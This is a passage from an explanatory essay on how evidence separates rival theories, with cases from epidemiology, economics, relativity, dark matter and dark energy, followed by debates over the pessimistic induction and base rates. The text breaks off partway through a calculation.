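Twins provided a better test. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues studied 3,274 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ever smoked (*Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*). In 40 of these pairs one twin developed lung cancer, and in 35 of the 40 it was the smoker. If genes explained the whole association between smoking and lung cancer, either twin would have been equally likely to be the one with cancer, and the chance of a result this lopsided against the smokers would be less than one in a million. The twins had still chosen whether to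 smoke, so some difference other than genes could have played a part, but Fisher's genetic explanation fails. He was right that genes matter, since they account for some of the variation in lung cancer risk. One of the known variants is associated with lung cancer only among smokers, which suggests that it contributes to the disease in combination with smoking or through its effect on smoking.

### Hormones and heart disease

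Many women take estrogen after menopause to relieve hot flushes, and by the 1990s many doctors thought it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies. Women who took estrogen alone had a 30% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who took no hormones, and women who took estrogen with progestin, a second hormone, had a 34% lower risk. The treatment also improves cholesterol levels, which offered a plausible mechanism.

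The statistical case here was much weaker than the one for smoking. A ratio of 0.66 means that non-users had about 1.5 times the risk of users. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a hidden difference could explain this if a and b were both about 2.4, compared with 21 for smoking. Candidates for such a difference were easy to think of, since women who took hormones tended to be better off and to see doctors more often.

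The Women's Health Initiative tested the idea by randomly assigning 8,506 women to take estrogen and progestin and 8,102 to take a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported that the organisers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the harms, especially breast cancer, outweighed the benefits. By then 164 women in the hormone group and 122 in the placebo group had developed coronary heart disease. The hazard ratio, the hormone group's rate divided by the placebo group's, was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

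The evidence that hormones harmed the heart was fairly weak. The investigators had checked the data repeatedly during the trial, and adjusting for this widened the interval to between 0.85 and 1.97. A later review of the cases lowered the ratio to 1.24. The evidence against the expected protection was stronger, because even the wider interval excludes both 0.66 and 0.70. The trial did confirm the observational findings that the hormones prevent hip fractures and probably increase breast cancer.

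The two kinds of study may disagree about the heart because they followed women over different periods of hormone use. In the first year of the trial, 43 women in the hormone group and 23 in the placebo group developed coronary heart disease, a ratio of 1.78. In the next three years the ratios were 1.15, 1.06 and 0.99. The numbers are small and the ratio rose again in the fifth year, so this pattern is uncertain. But if the risk is highest at the start, a study that enrols women who have been taking hormones for years will miss those who had heart attacks soon after starting.

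*Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial with an observational study run by the same organisation. After adjustment for age alone, the observational ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. When the researchers also accounted for the time since each woman started treatment and other differences between users and non-users, the results became similar, although some of the gap for stroke remained.

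*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested hormones protect against heart disease. It treated the study's records as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period, so most of the apparent protection disappeared without any new data. Both estimates had wide margins of error.

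Age may also matter. The women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who take hormones start around the menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's ratios as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past the menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. Hernán and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, confirms that women in the trials were generally older and less healthy than those in the observational studies. However, researchers proposed that timing matters after seeing the trial's results, and dividing a trial into subgroups leaves few cases in each. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) suggests that the type of treatment may matter too,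 since a parallel trial of estrogen alone found no significant increase in coronary heart disease.

Hidden differences between users and non-users probably explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also measured the effect in different women and at different stages of treatment.

### The Phillips curve

Economists can seldom assign treatments at random, but a government intervenes in the economy when it changes its policy. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1913:

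w = 9.638/u^1.394 − 0.9

Here w is the yearly growth of wages and u the unemployment rate, both in per cent. The curve gives wage growth of about 2.8% when unemployment is 2%, and no growth when unemployment is 5.5%. It came close to the figures for 1948 to 1957, which Phillips had not used to fit it. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and described it as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment, though they warned that the available choices might change.

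It did change, as official American figures show.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% |

In the 1960s, inflation rose while unemployment fell, as the Phillips curve implied. But unemployment was almost the same in 1963, 1971 and 1979, even though inflation was far higher in 1971 than in 1963, and far higher again in 1979.

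Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted a shift of this kind in the late 1960s. They argued that inflation reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expect:

inflation = expected inflation + a(u* − u)

where u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations and a is a positive constant. Suppose a is 1, u* is 5%, and people expect this year's inflation to equal last year's. If a government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation rises by one percentage point every year. While inflation stayed low and people expected little of it, this theory and a fixed curve fitted much the same data. They came apart when inflation stayed high long enough for people to expect it.

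Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976. Economists estimated the numbers in their models from past data, then kept those numbers fixed when predicting the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that the numbers partly reflect how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when they know the policy has changed. The same problem arises for any forecaster, human or machine, whose actions change what it is forecasting.

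One of his examples was a firm that sees the price of its product rise but cannot tell whether all prices are rising. It should produce more only if its own price has risen relative to others. If relative prices have variance τ² and the general price level has variance σ², the firm should attribute this share of an unexpected rise to its own market:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the two variances are equal, the firm treats a surprise rise of 4% as a relative rise of 2%. If a new policy makes σ² three times as large, the firm treats the same surprise as a relative rise of only 1%, so it increases production half as much. An economist who had estimated the firm's response under the old policy would then predict twice the actual effect. If everyone expects the rise, the firm does not respond at all.

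The early shift of the curve supports Friedman, Phelps and Lucas. In 1971, two years before the first big rise in oil prices, inflation was already about three percentage points higher than in 1963, at similar unemployment. Lucas also compared 18 countries in 1973 and found that extra spending raised output much less where spending was very unstable, as his theory implied. But that comparison rested mainly on Argentina and Paraguay, the only two countries with very unstable spending.

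Changes in policy and expectations cannot explain all of the inflation of the 1970s. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, food prices jumped, and the American government removed price controls. Robert Gordon added food and energy prices to a Phillips curve equation and found that it could track the decade's inflation well. Alan Blinder and Jeremy Rudd later concluded that these shocks explain most of the two large peaks in inflation. James Forder, a historian of economics, disputes the usual story that governments in the 1960s deliberately accepted inflation because of the Phillips curve.

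A more direct test came in October 1979, when the American central bank under Paul Volcker began a much stricter policy against inflation. Lucas's argument suggests that equations fitted to earlier data should then have failed, but Olivier Blanchard found in 1984 that a Phillips curve that allowed for past inflation still fit the data well. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, but average unemployment reached 9.7% in 1982. If people had believed in the new policy, they should have lowered their inflation expectations quickly, and unemployment should have risen less. Many people may not have believed in it, which would reconcile the result with Lucas's argument but also makes that argument harder to test.

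In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the studies that had cited Lucas's paper and found very little evidence that the problem he described had undermined particular equations. Lucas showed that a fitted relation can fail when policy changes, but economists have to measure how much it fails in each case. For the 1970s, the best-supported explanation combines rising expectations of inflation with the shocks to food and energy prices. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed, because policy and prices changed together and there was no control group.

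## Which rival theories have not come apart?

Some rival theories are empirically equivalent, so no evidence would help decide between them. Others make different predictions, but nobody has yet determined which predictions are correct. Better analysis may yet settle another dispute, about how much of the inflation of the 1970s came from people's expectations.

### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity

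The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz believed that light travels at speed c through an ether at rest. The Earth moves through this ether at some speed v, which should affect light in a laboratory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect by sending light out and back along two arms of length L, one pointing along the Earth's motion and the other across it. With β = v/c, the round trips should take

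- 2L/[c(1 − β²)] along the motion
- 2L/[c√(1 − β²)] across it

Michelson and Morley did not find the expected difference between the two light travel times. George FitzGerald and Lorentz independently suggested that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − β²), which would make the two times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the planet would be about 6 centimetres shorter in that direction, but no one could measure this with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too.

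Both trips would still take longer than in a laboratory at rest, so a good clock could reveal the motion unless moving clocks run slow by the same factor. Timing light in one direction requires two synchronized clocks. Suppose experimenters synchronize them with a light signal, assuming that it takes equally long each way. In the ether, a signal between clocks a distance d apart takes d/(c − v) forwards and d/(c + v) backwards, so the experimenters set the front clock behind by about vd/c². For clocks 300,000 kilometres apart that move with the Earth, this is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light then appears to travel at speed c in both directions. Lorentz introduced a "local time" of this form in 1895 as a mathematical aid, but he accepted it as the time that moving clocks show only after 1905.

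Contraction, slow clocks and local time together give

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − β²)

Here x and t are position and time in the ether, and x′ and t′ are what moving instruments show. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations without an ether, by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone in steady motion. In his theory x′ and t′ are as real as x and t. Janssen describes Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as competing interpretations of Lorentz invariance, meaning that the laws of physics keep their form when x′ and t′ replace x and t. Lorentz could derive this from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but he had to assume it for all other forces. With that assumption, any process in a laboratory at rest has a counterpart in a moving laboratory that gives the same reading on every instrument.

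Only the completed ether theory is empirically equivalent to relativity. Lorentz's 1904 version predicted a tiny jolt when someone charges a moving condenser, which relativity rules out. The effect was too small for the apparatus of the time to detect, and it disappears if one adds Einstein's result that energy has mass to the ether theory.

Experiments on fast electrons tested Lorentz's and Einstein's theories against Max Abraham's, which treated the electron as a rigid sphere that does not contract. At 70% of the speed of light, Abraham's theory predicted that an electron would be 1.30 times as hard to deflect as its ordinary mass would suggest, while the other two both predicted 1.40. Walter Kaufmann concluded in 1906 that his measurements favoured Abraham. Alfred Bucherer found the opposite in 1908, and later experiments supported him. No measurement of this kind could distinguish Lorentz's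 theory from Einstein's, because both predicted the same result.

There is a good argument for preferring Einstein's special relativity to Lorentz's ether theory, although Lorentz thought the choice was a matter of taste. In the 1970s physicists at CERN found that muons, which are unstable particles, lived about 29 times as long when circulating at 99.94% of the speed of light as they do at rest. Muons decay through the weak nuclear force, which nobody knew about in 1905. A defender of the ether can assume that this force is Lorentz invariant too, but can't explain why every force has this property, which makes the ether undetectable. In Einstein's theory the longer life follows from the structure of space and time, whatever force causes the decay.

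Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, argues that evidence can give a fully objective choice between the two theories, but virtues such as simplicity cannot. The argument relies on Laudan and Leplin's point that evidence can support a theory that doesn't predict it. General relativity is one plausible source of such evidence. It treats special relativity as correct in any small region, so its success in explaining Mercury's orbit also supports Einstein's account of space and time. A defender of the ether could reply that gravity also distorts rulers and clocks, so the evidence makes the ether hard to believe in but does not refute it.

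### Speeds that make no difference

Van Fraassen's example of universes at rest and in motion has a simpler remedy. Newton believed in absolute space, so for him the solar system had some true velocity u through it. If we add u to the velocity of everything, each position x becomes x + ut. The distances between bodies stay the same, and so do the accelerations, because

d²(x + ut)/dt² = d²x/dt²

Newton's gravity depends only on masses and distances, so his laws hold exactly as before. Each value of u therefore gives a different but empirically equivalent theory.

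Acuña argues that the fault lies in the theory, because u plays no part in deriving any prediction. Newton could not drop u, because he used absolute space to define acceleration, which has visible effects such as the curved surface of water in a spinning bucket. Twentieth-century mathematicians found a way to define acceleration without absolute velocity, in a structure called neo-Newtonian spacetime. If a train starts from rest at a platform and is moving at 30 metres per second relative to it a minute later, its average acceleration is 0.5 metres per second squared, however fast the platform is moving through space.

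Dropping absolute velocity from Newton's theory loses no predictions and leaves one theory instead of infinitely many. Dropping the ether's state of rest similarly turns Lorentz's theory into Einstein's. But whether a claim is surplus depends on what else physicists believe. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, point out that Bohm's theory requires absolute velocities, so physicists who accepted it would have to bring absolute velocities back.

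### One theory in two wordings

Another pair comes from Newton's law of gravity. If Φ is the gravitational potential, a falling body obeys

d²x/dt² = −∇Φ

which Newton's followers read as a force pulling the body off its straight path. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed that one can move the force to the other side:

d²x/dt² + ∇Φ = 0

This is the equation of the straightest possible path in a curved spacetime. In this version, no force acts on an apple as it falls. The apple's mass appears in neither equation, so both versions predict that all bodies fall the same way, whatever their mass. The philosopher of physics John Earman has used the two versions as an example of underdetermination.

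One response is that these are two wordings of a single theory. Quine proposed that any two empirically equivalent formulations express one theory if we can turn one into the other by systematically replacing its terms, as when a physics book swaps the words "electron" and "proton" throughout.

Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, shows that the test is harder to apply than it looks. Quine's own example, which he credited to Henri Poincaré, compares an infinite universe with a finite one in which everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. In one of Poincaré's versions, people live on a disc of radius R, and their measuring rods shrink in proportion to R² − r² at a distance r from the centre. The distance they measure from the centre is

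(R/2) ln[(R + r)/(R − r)]

On a disc with a radius of 100 metres, the inhabitants would count 55 metres from the centre to halfway to the edge, 147 metres to the 90-metre point and 265 metres to the 99-metre point. They would never reach the edge, so they would take their world to be infinite. Quine thought the finite and infinite descriptions were one theory. Magnus objects that the finite universe has a unique centre and nothing in the infinite one corresponds to it. The two are then different theories by Quine's own test, even though nobody inside could locate the centre.

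Scientists can also be wrong about whether two theories are equivalent. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger and Carl Eckart argued that Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics were equivalent, and physicists soon treated them as one theory. Magnus cites work by F. A. Muller showing that they were not yet equivalent. Schrödinger took the electron to be a spread-out cloud of charge, which implied that a small detector would sometimes catch only part of it. Matrix mechanics did not imply this. Later versions did become two forms of one theory, partly because physicists developed them on the assumption that they already were.

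Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that no rule can determine when to merge two theories, but they give two reasons to keep theories separate. One is that future instruments may detect the difference. Before anyone had detected a neutrino, for example, it would have been rash to treat neutrinos as just a way of speaking. The other is that the disputed idea helps scientists develop the theory. This second reason applies to both versions of Newtonian gravity. Engineers find forces easier to calculate with, while the curved version makes it much clearer how Newton's theory arises from Einstein's as an approximation. That is a reason to keep both versions, but it does not show that they make conflicting claims about the world.

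### Universes no observer could tell apart

General relativity allows rivals that clearly differ in more than wording. In a hypothetical universe, space has one dimension and forms a loop that doubles in length every 10 billion years. The expansion carries distant objects away so fast that light can only ever cover a limited part of the loop. Measured at the loop's initial size, that part is c/H, or 14.4 billion light years, where H is the expansion rate. If the loop was initially longer than 28.9 billion light years, nobody will ever see the same object by looking in both directions.

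A second loop could be twice as long, with everything in it happening twice, at opposite points. Every observer in it would see exactly what a counterpart in the shorter loop sees. In 1977 Clark Glymour and David Malament described such pairs in general relativity, and in 2009 John Manchak proved that for almost every spacetime there is a different one that its observers could never rule out.

The responses that worked for Newton and Lorentz don't work here. The longer universe contains twice as many objects, so the two theories differ in more than wording. Evidence from other theories can't settle the choice, because the same laws hold in both universes. Calling it an implausible coincidence that everything happens twice is a judgement about what to expect in places nobody can see. The choice will stay open permanently, but it concerns how much exists far away, not the laws of nature.

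Critics object that nearly all the convincing examples of permanent underdetermination come from mathematical physics, so they are weak evidence about the rest of science. The objection has some merit, because each example depends on an exact change, such as adding the same velocity to everything, that leaves all observable quantities unchanged. A theory about the causes of a disease has no obvious change of this kind, and it has consequences in so many other subjects that a real rival would probably make a different prediction in at least one of them. But equivalence can be proved only for exact theories, so two theories in biology could be empirically equivalent without anyone being able to show it.

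### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

Astronomers have not yet settled two large disputes in which the rivals do make different predictions. One began with galaxies, whose outer stars and gas move too fast for the gravity of the matter we can see. As with Mercury, the explanation could be unseen matter or a different law. Most astronomers accept dark matter, which gives off no light. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom instead proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, in which gravity is stronger than Newton's law implies wherever accelerations fall below about a₀ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Far from the centre of a galaxy with visible mass M, the orbital speed v then settles at a constant value given by

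v⁴ = GMa₀

For a galaxy with 60 billion times the Sun's mass in visible matter, MOND predicts an orbital speed of 176 kilometres per second far from the centre. Newton's law gives only 92 at 100,000 light years if there is no dark matter. Dark matter can make up the difference if its mass is 2.7 times that of the visible matter within that distance, and 6.3 times within 200,000 light years. We can always choose an arrangement of dark matter that fits MOND's speeds, so measuring these speeds cannot by itself rule out dark matter. The measurements could have ruled out MOND, because its predictions can be adjusted much less once the visible mass is known. The best argument for MOND is that it has done well on many galaxies despite this risk.

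MOND has more trouble with clusters of galaxies. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other, and the collision slowed their gas, which is most of their visible matter. Douglas Clowe's group reported in 2006 that most of the mass, which they located by how it bends light, is with the galaxies, not the gas. The separation was eight times the typical error (8σ). MOND's supporters can reply that clusters contain some unseen matter, but this removes much of the theory's appeal. Dark matter also explains the pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik matched that pattern in 2021 with a relativistic version of MOND, by adding a field that behaves like dark matter in the young universe.

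Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances offer a cleaner test. For two stars with a combined mass of 1.5 Suns, the acceleration falls to a₀ when they are about 8,600 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. A sphere of that radius should contain only about one Earth mass of dark matter, too little to noticeably speed up their orbits, whereas under MOND they could orbit almost 20% faster. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported such an effect in 2023 at about 10σ, using Gaia data. Indranil Banik's group also analysed Gaia data, but found no effect and excluded MOND at 16σ. In 2025 Chae found the effect again, at about 4σ, in a smaller sample with better measurements of the stars' speeds.

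The opposite results are both too significant for measurement error to be the main problem. The two sides make different auxiliary assumptions, especially about how many of the pairs contain a hidden third star, which would also raise the speeds. Longer records of the stars' motions should reveal many of these companions. If the effect remained after accounting for them, dark matter could not explain it.

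On balance the evidence favours dark matter, mainly because of galaxy clusters and the microwave background, but nobody has detected a dark matter particle. In 2025 the LZ experiment, which uses ten tonnes of liquid xenon underground in South Dakota, found no sign of one in its largest dataset. Detecting a particle with the right properties would largely settle the question, but failing to detect one can't rule out dark matter, because it might affect ordinary matter only through gravity.

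### Is dark energy constant?

The second dispute is about why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which two teams discovered in 1998. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy. In the standard model it is a cosmological constant, so each cubic metre of space always contains the same amount. The main alternative is that the amount changes. To test this, cosmologists use the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, w, and let it vary as

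w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

Three kinds of evidence bear on these numbers. The microwave background shows what the early universe was like. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies with a slight tendency to lie about 500 million light years apart, which astronomers can use to measure distances. Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae have nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness shows how far away they are. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which surveys millions of galaxies, reported that the three together favoured dark energy that changes over time.

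*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews how that result has changed since then and adds a new one from a combined catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) uses all six years of Dark Energy Survey (DES) data, including measurements of how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. Every result in the table also uses data from DESI and the microwave background.

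| Other data used | Year | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ supernovae | 2025 | 2.8σ |
| Union3 supernovae | 2025 | 3.8σ |
| DES supernovae | 2025 | 4.2σ |
| DES supernovae, reanalysed | 2026 | 3.2σ |
| Pantheon+, with new masses for the host galaxies | 2026 | 3.2σ |
| Union3.1, with new masses for the host galaxies | 2026 | 3.4σ |
| Pantheon+ and DES combined (Camilleri and colleagues) | 2026 | 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the method |
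| DES supernovae, clustering and light-bending (Abbott and colleagues) | 2026 | 3.0σ |
| DES clustering and light-bending, no supernovae (Abbott and colleagues) | 2026 | 2.6σ |

If dark energy were constant, a result of 4.2σ or more would occur by chance about one time in 37,000, and a result of 3σ or more about one time in 370. Physicists usually want 5σ, or one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery. The results have moved closer together, and the highest has fallen. They also share most of their data, so several results near 3σ are not much stronger evidence than one. Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak preference for changing dark energy when they used a Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a theory for extra adjustable numbers.

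The disagreement is about small effects. In the best fit from Camilleri and colleagues (w₀ = −0.861, wₐ = −0.60), dark energy was about 6% less dense than today when the universe was half its present size, and about 5% denser than today some 3.5 billion years ago. Errors in comparing near and distant supernovae could therefore change the result substantially. George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, pointed to a shift of about 4% in relative brightness between two of the catalogues. The DES team replied that improved modelling and corrections for missing faint supernovae explain most of the shift. Reanalysing the DES supernovae lowered the combined data's preference for changing dark energy by about 1σ, but moved the result from the supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ.

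Specialists remain divided. Schilling (2026) reports in *Dark energy could be fading* that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced by the DESI result, while Efstathiou is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. In the best fit, w passes through −1, which Abbott and colleagues note cannot happen in the simplest theories of changing dark energy, which use a single field. Either the measurements are slightly off, or the right theory is more complicated than most people expected.

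More data should help soon. The Euclid space telescope released its first large catalogue in November 2026, but the measurements needed for cosmology will follow in June 2027, according to Aussel (2026) in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*. Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, expect the first results on dark energy at about the same time. If dark energy changes as much as the best fit implies, halving the errors would raise the significance from 3.3σ to about 6.6σ. If it is constant, better data will bring the estimates closer to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0, but cannot rule out a change too small to measure.

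## How often did rivals that fitted the data come apart?

Searches of the literature found no published count of how often later evidence distinguished between rival theories that had fitted the data equally well. Such a count would help us better judge whether present disputes, such as the one over dark energy, are likely to be settled. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, doubt that anyone could sample past theories fairly. They ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that its supporters disagreed and changed their views over time. They also quote Peter Lewis, who wrote in 2001 that nobody had attempted a thorough survey of past theories, successful and unsuccessful.

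Counting pairs of rival theories would be even harder, because we would have to show that both theories in each pair fitted the evidence at the same time. Philosophers have instead argued about how often scientists abandoned successful theories.

### Laudan's list

The pessimistic induction is the argument that scientists will probably abandon their present theories, because they abandoned successful ones in the past. Its best-known support is a list of twelve theories that Laudan (1981) gives in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. They include:

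- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine
- the phlogiston theory, in which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston
- the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid
- the ethers that were supposed to carry light and electromagnetic forces
- the spontaneous generation of living things

Laudan says each theory was once successful but relied on something we now think does not exist. He guessed there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose central terms we still think refer to real things.

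The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions this ratio of six to one, since philosophers have no agreed way to count theories or judge their success. It also questions whether the humoral theory ever had evidence comparable to that for modern medicine. Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers later compiled lists with more impressive successes, such as Niels Bohr's correct prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium from a model of the atom that physicists later gave up. These lists show that false theories can predict well, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many successful theories the compilers left out.

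Ludwig Fahrbach, in a passage quoted in Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, points out that scientists had abandoned everything on Laudan's list more than 100 years earlier, during the first 5% of all scientific work. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, he estimates that the amount of research has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so that scientists have done about 90% of it since the Second World War. He argues in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (2009) that this growth is a reason to reject the pessimistic induction.

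The philosopher Brad Wray replies that scientists in earlier generations could have said the same about their own theories, and many of those theories later failed. The arithmetic supports him, because if the amount of research always doubles every 20 years, then at any date about 97% of it was done in the previous hundred years. Fahrbach answers that we should judge a theory by how many tests it has passed and how varied they were. By that standard, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table are far ahead of any theory that scientists later gave up. This is convincing for those two examples. But he excludes fundamental physics, partly because he thinks it contains rivals that no evidence can distinguish, and most of the well-documented pairs of rivals come from physics.

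Even a complete list of abandoned theories would not show how many pairs of rivals were later distinguished by evidence. Physicists gave up Lorentz's ether although no experiment could distinguish his completed theory from Einstein's. Fresnel's ether is on Laudan's list, but his wave theory of light had earlier replaced Newton's particle theory. Laudan also lists both the caloric theory and its rival, the theory that heat is a vibration. Observations did distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, yet astronomers still use Newton's for most calculations, so one could classify it as abandoned or as kept.

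### Forty entries from reference books

Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked cases with a random sample. He searched for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit" in modern Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics, and in a companion to the history of modern science. He drew 40 of the 1,046 resulting entries at random and classified them by whether scientists still accept them.

| Status | Number | Examples |
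|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | atom, photon, enzyme, covalent bonds |
| Abandoned | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | superstrings, multiverse, jumping genes |

Only 7.5% of the 40 sampled entries had been abandoned, with a margin of error from about 2% to 20%. The choice of books is a more serious problem. Editors of modern chemistry dictionaries mostly choose terms that chemists still use, so a sample of entries tends to miss abandoned ideas. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries also cover discarded ideas such as phlogiston, but nobody knows what share of discarded ideas the editors included. A fairer test would sample reference works from, say, 1850 and check how many of their entries scientists still accept.

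Mizrahi's classification is also doubtful in places. It counts ion, ion pair, counterions, radical ion and ion atmosphere as five separate successes, though they all depend on the idea of an ion. It does not count jumping genes or epigenesis as successes, though biologists have long accepted jumping genes, for which Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983. They also accept the main idea of epigenesis, that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a ready-made miniature. Correcting these two entries would make the result slightly more favourable to science, but the need to correct them shows how much depends on who sorts the entries.

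Mizrahi also took 50 search results from recent journal articles in the life sciences and 50 from physics. He found 32 current posits in the life sciences results and 42 in the physics results, and compared these totals with the twelve theories on Laudan's list. This comparison means little, because Laudan listed only examples of abandoned theories.

Mizrahi is right that Laudan's list does not represent science as a whole. But his own sample does not show how often later evidence distinguished between rival theories that had fitted the same data. For example, electrons are among his accepted posits, but physicists argued for years over whether cathode rays, which turned out to consist of electrons, were particles or waves.

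### Stanford's missing rivals and Norton's single survivors

Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives is closer to a count of pairs of rival theories. He holds that scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory while overlooking a rival that fitted the evidence equally well and was later accepted. He concludes that our present theories probably have overlooked rivals too.

Each of Stanford's historical cases is a pair of theories that fitted the same data, but the method of finding them favours pairs that later evidence told apart. Historians can identify an overlooked theory only if someone later proposed it, usually with the help of new evidence. Stanford's cases can therefore show that scientists often overlooked good rivals, but not what share of all such pairs later evidence told apart.

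Norton (2024) reads history more optimistically in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, arguing that scientists in a mature field keep a single theory within the range where it has been tested. Euclid's geometry and Newton's mechanics, for example, still work for nearly every practical purpose.

Norton also explains why one theory should win. He thinks scientists draw conclusions from evidence by relying on other facts about the same subject. A small advantage therefore lets a theory's supporters establish more facts, which they can use to gain further advantages, while the other theory needs more and more repairs.

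One example is a pair of theories about the expanding universe. In the big bang theory the universe was once hot and dense, while in the steady state theory new matter keeps appearing, so the universe always looks much the same. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation coming from all over the sky, as the big bang theory implied. But they had measured it at only one wavelength, and supporters of the steady state theory looked for other sources. One idea was that space is slightly opaque and turns other radiation into this kind. That idea failed because space that opaque would hide distant radio sources that astronomers can see. In 1989 the COBE satellite measured the radiation across many wavelengths and found the spectrum that the big bang theory predicts.

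Norton accepts that our best theory may have a better rival that nobody has thought of. But he denies that two theories that disagree about facts could remain equally well supported forever, because some observation could decide between them. He allows a possible exception for subjects such as archaeology, where the evidence may no longer exist. The looped universes that no observer could tell apart look like another exception. Norton would avoid it by placing such differences outside empirical science, which narrows his claim.

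Norton's claim also depends on what counts as a mature science. If a science is mature only once it has settled on one theory, no example could count against his claim. Laudan made a similar complaint about philosophers who limited their claims to mature sciences.

Norton and Stanford can both be largely right. Newton's mechanics still works where people had tested it by 1850, as Norton says, but it fails near the speed of light, as Stanford's argument would lead us to expect. Stanford's argument matters more for anyone who wants to use a theory outside the conditions in which people have tested it.

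### The base rate fallacy

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, we expect one true positive and about 50 false ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Concluding that the chance is 95% is an example of the base rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the disease is.

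In 2000 Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument, the main argument for believing successful theories, makes the same mistake. The argument is that a false theory would hardly ever predict well, so one that does is probably true. But predictive success is like a positive medical test. If true theories are rare enough among those that scientists propose, most of the successful ones will still be false.

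Magnus and Callender show that the pessimistic induction has the same weakness. Suppose that true theories always succeed, that false ones succeed 5% of the time, and that six out of seven successful past theories were false, as Laudan's ratio implies. Then only about one past theory in 120 was true. But if one present theory in three is true, and false ones still succeed 5% of the time, 91% of successful present theories are true. So Laudan's ratio applies to present theories only if true theories are as rare now as they used to be, and the two sides have no agreed way to find that out.

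Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that the record of a research field can supply the missing base rate. Nyström (2025) sets out their argument in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*. Let P(success) be the chance that a new theory in the field will predict successfully, estimated from the share of earlier theories that did. Let k be the most that this chance could be for a false theory. A theory that succeeds is either true or false, so P(success) cannot be more than P(true) + k. Therefore

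P(true) ≥ P(success) − k

Here "true" means approximately true. If 40% of the theories in a field succeed and k is 10%, a new theory has at least a 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 chance of being true before anyone tests it. If it then succeeds, the chance that it is false is at most

0.1 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.175

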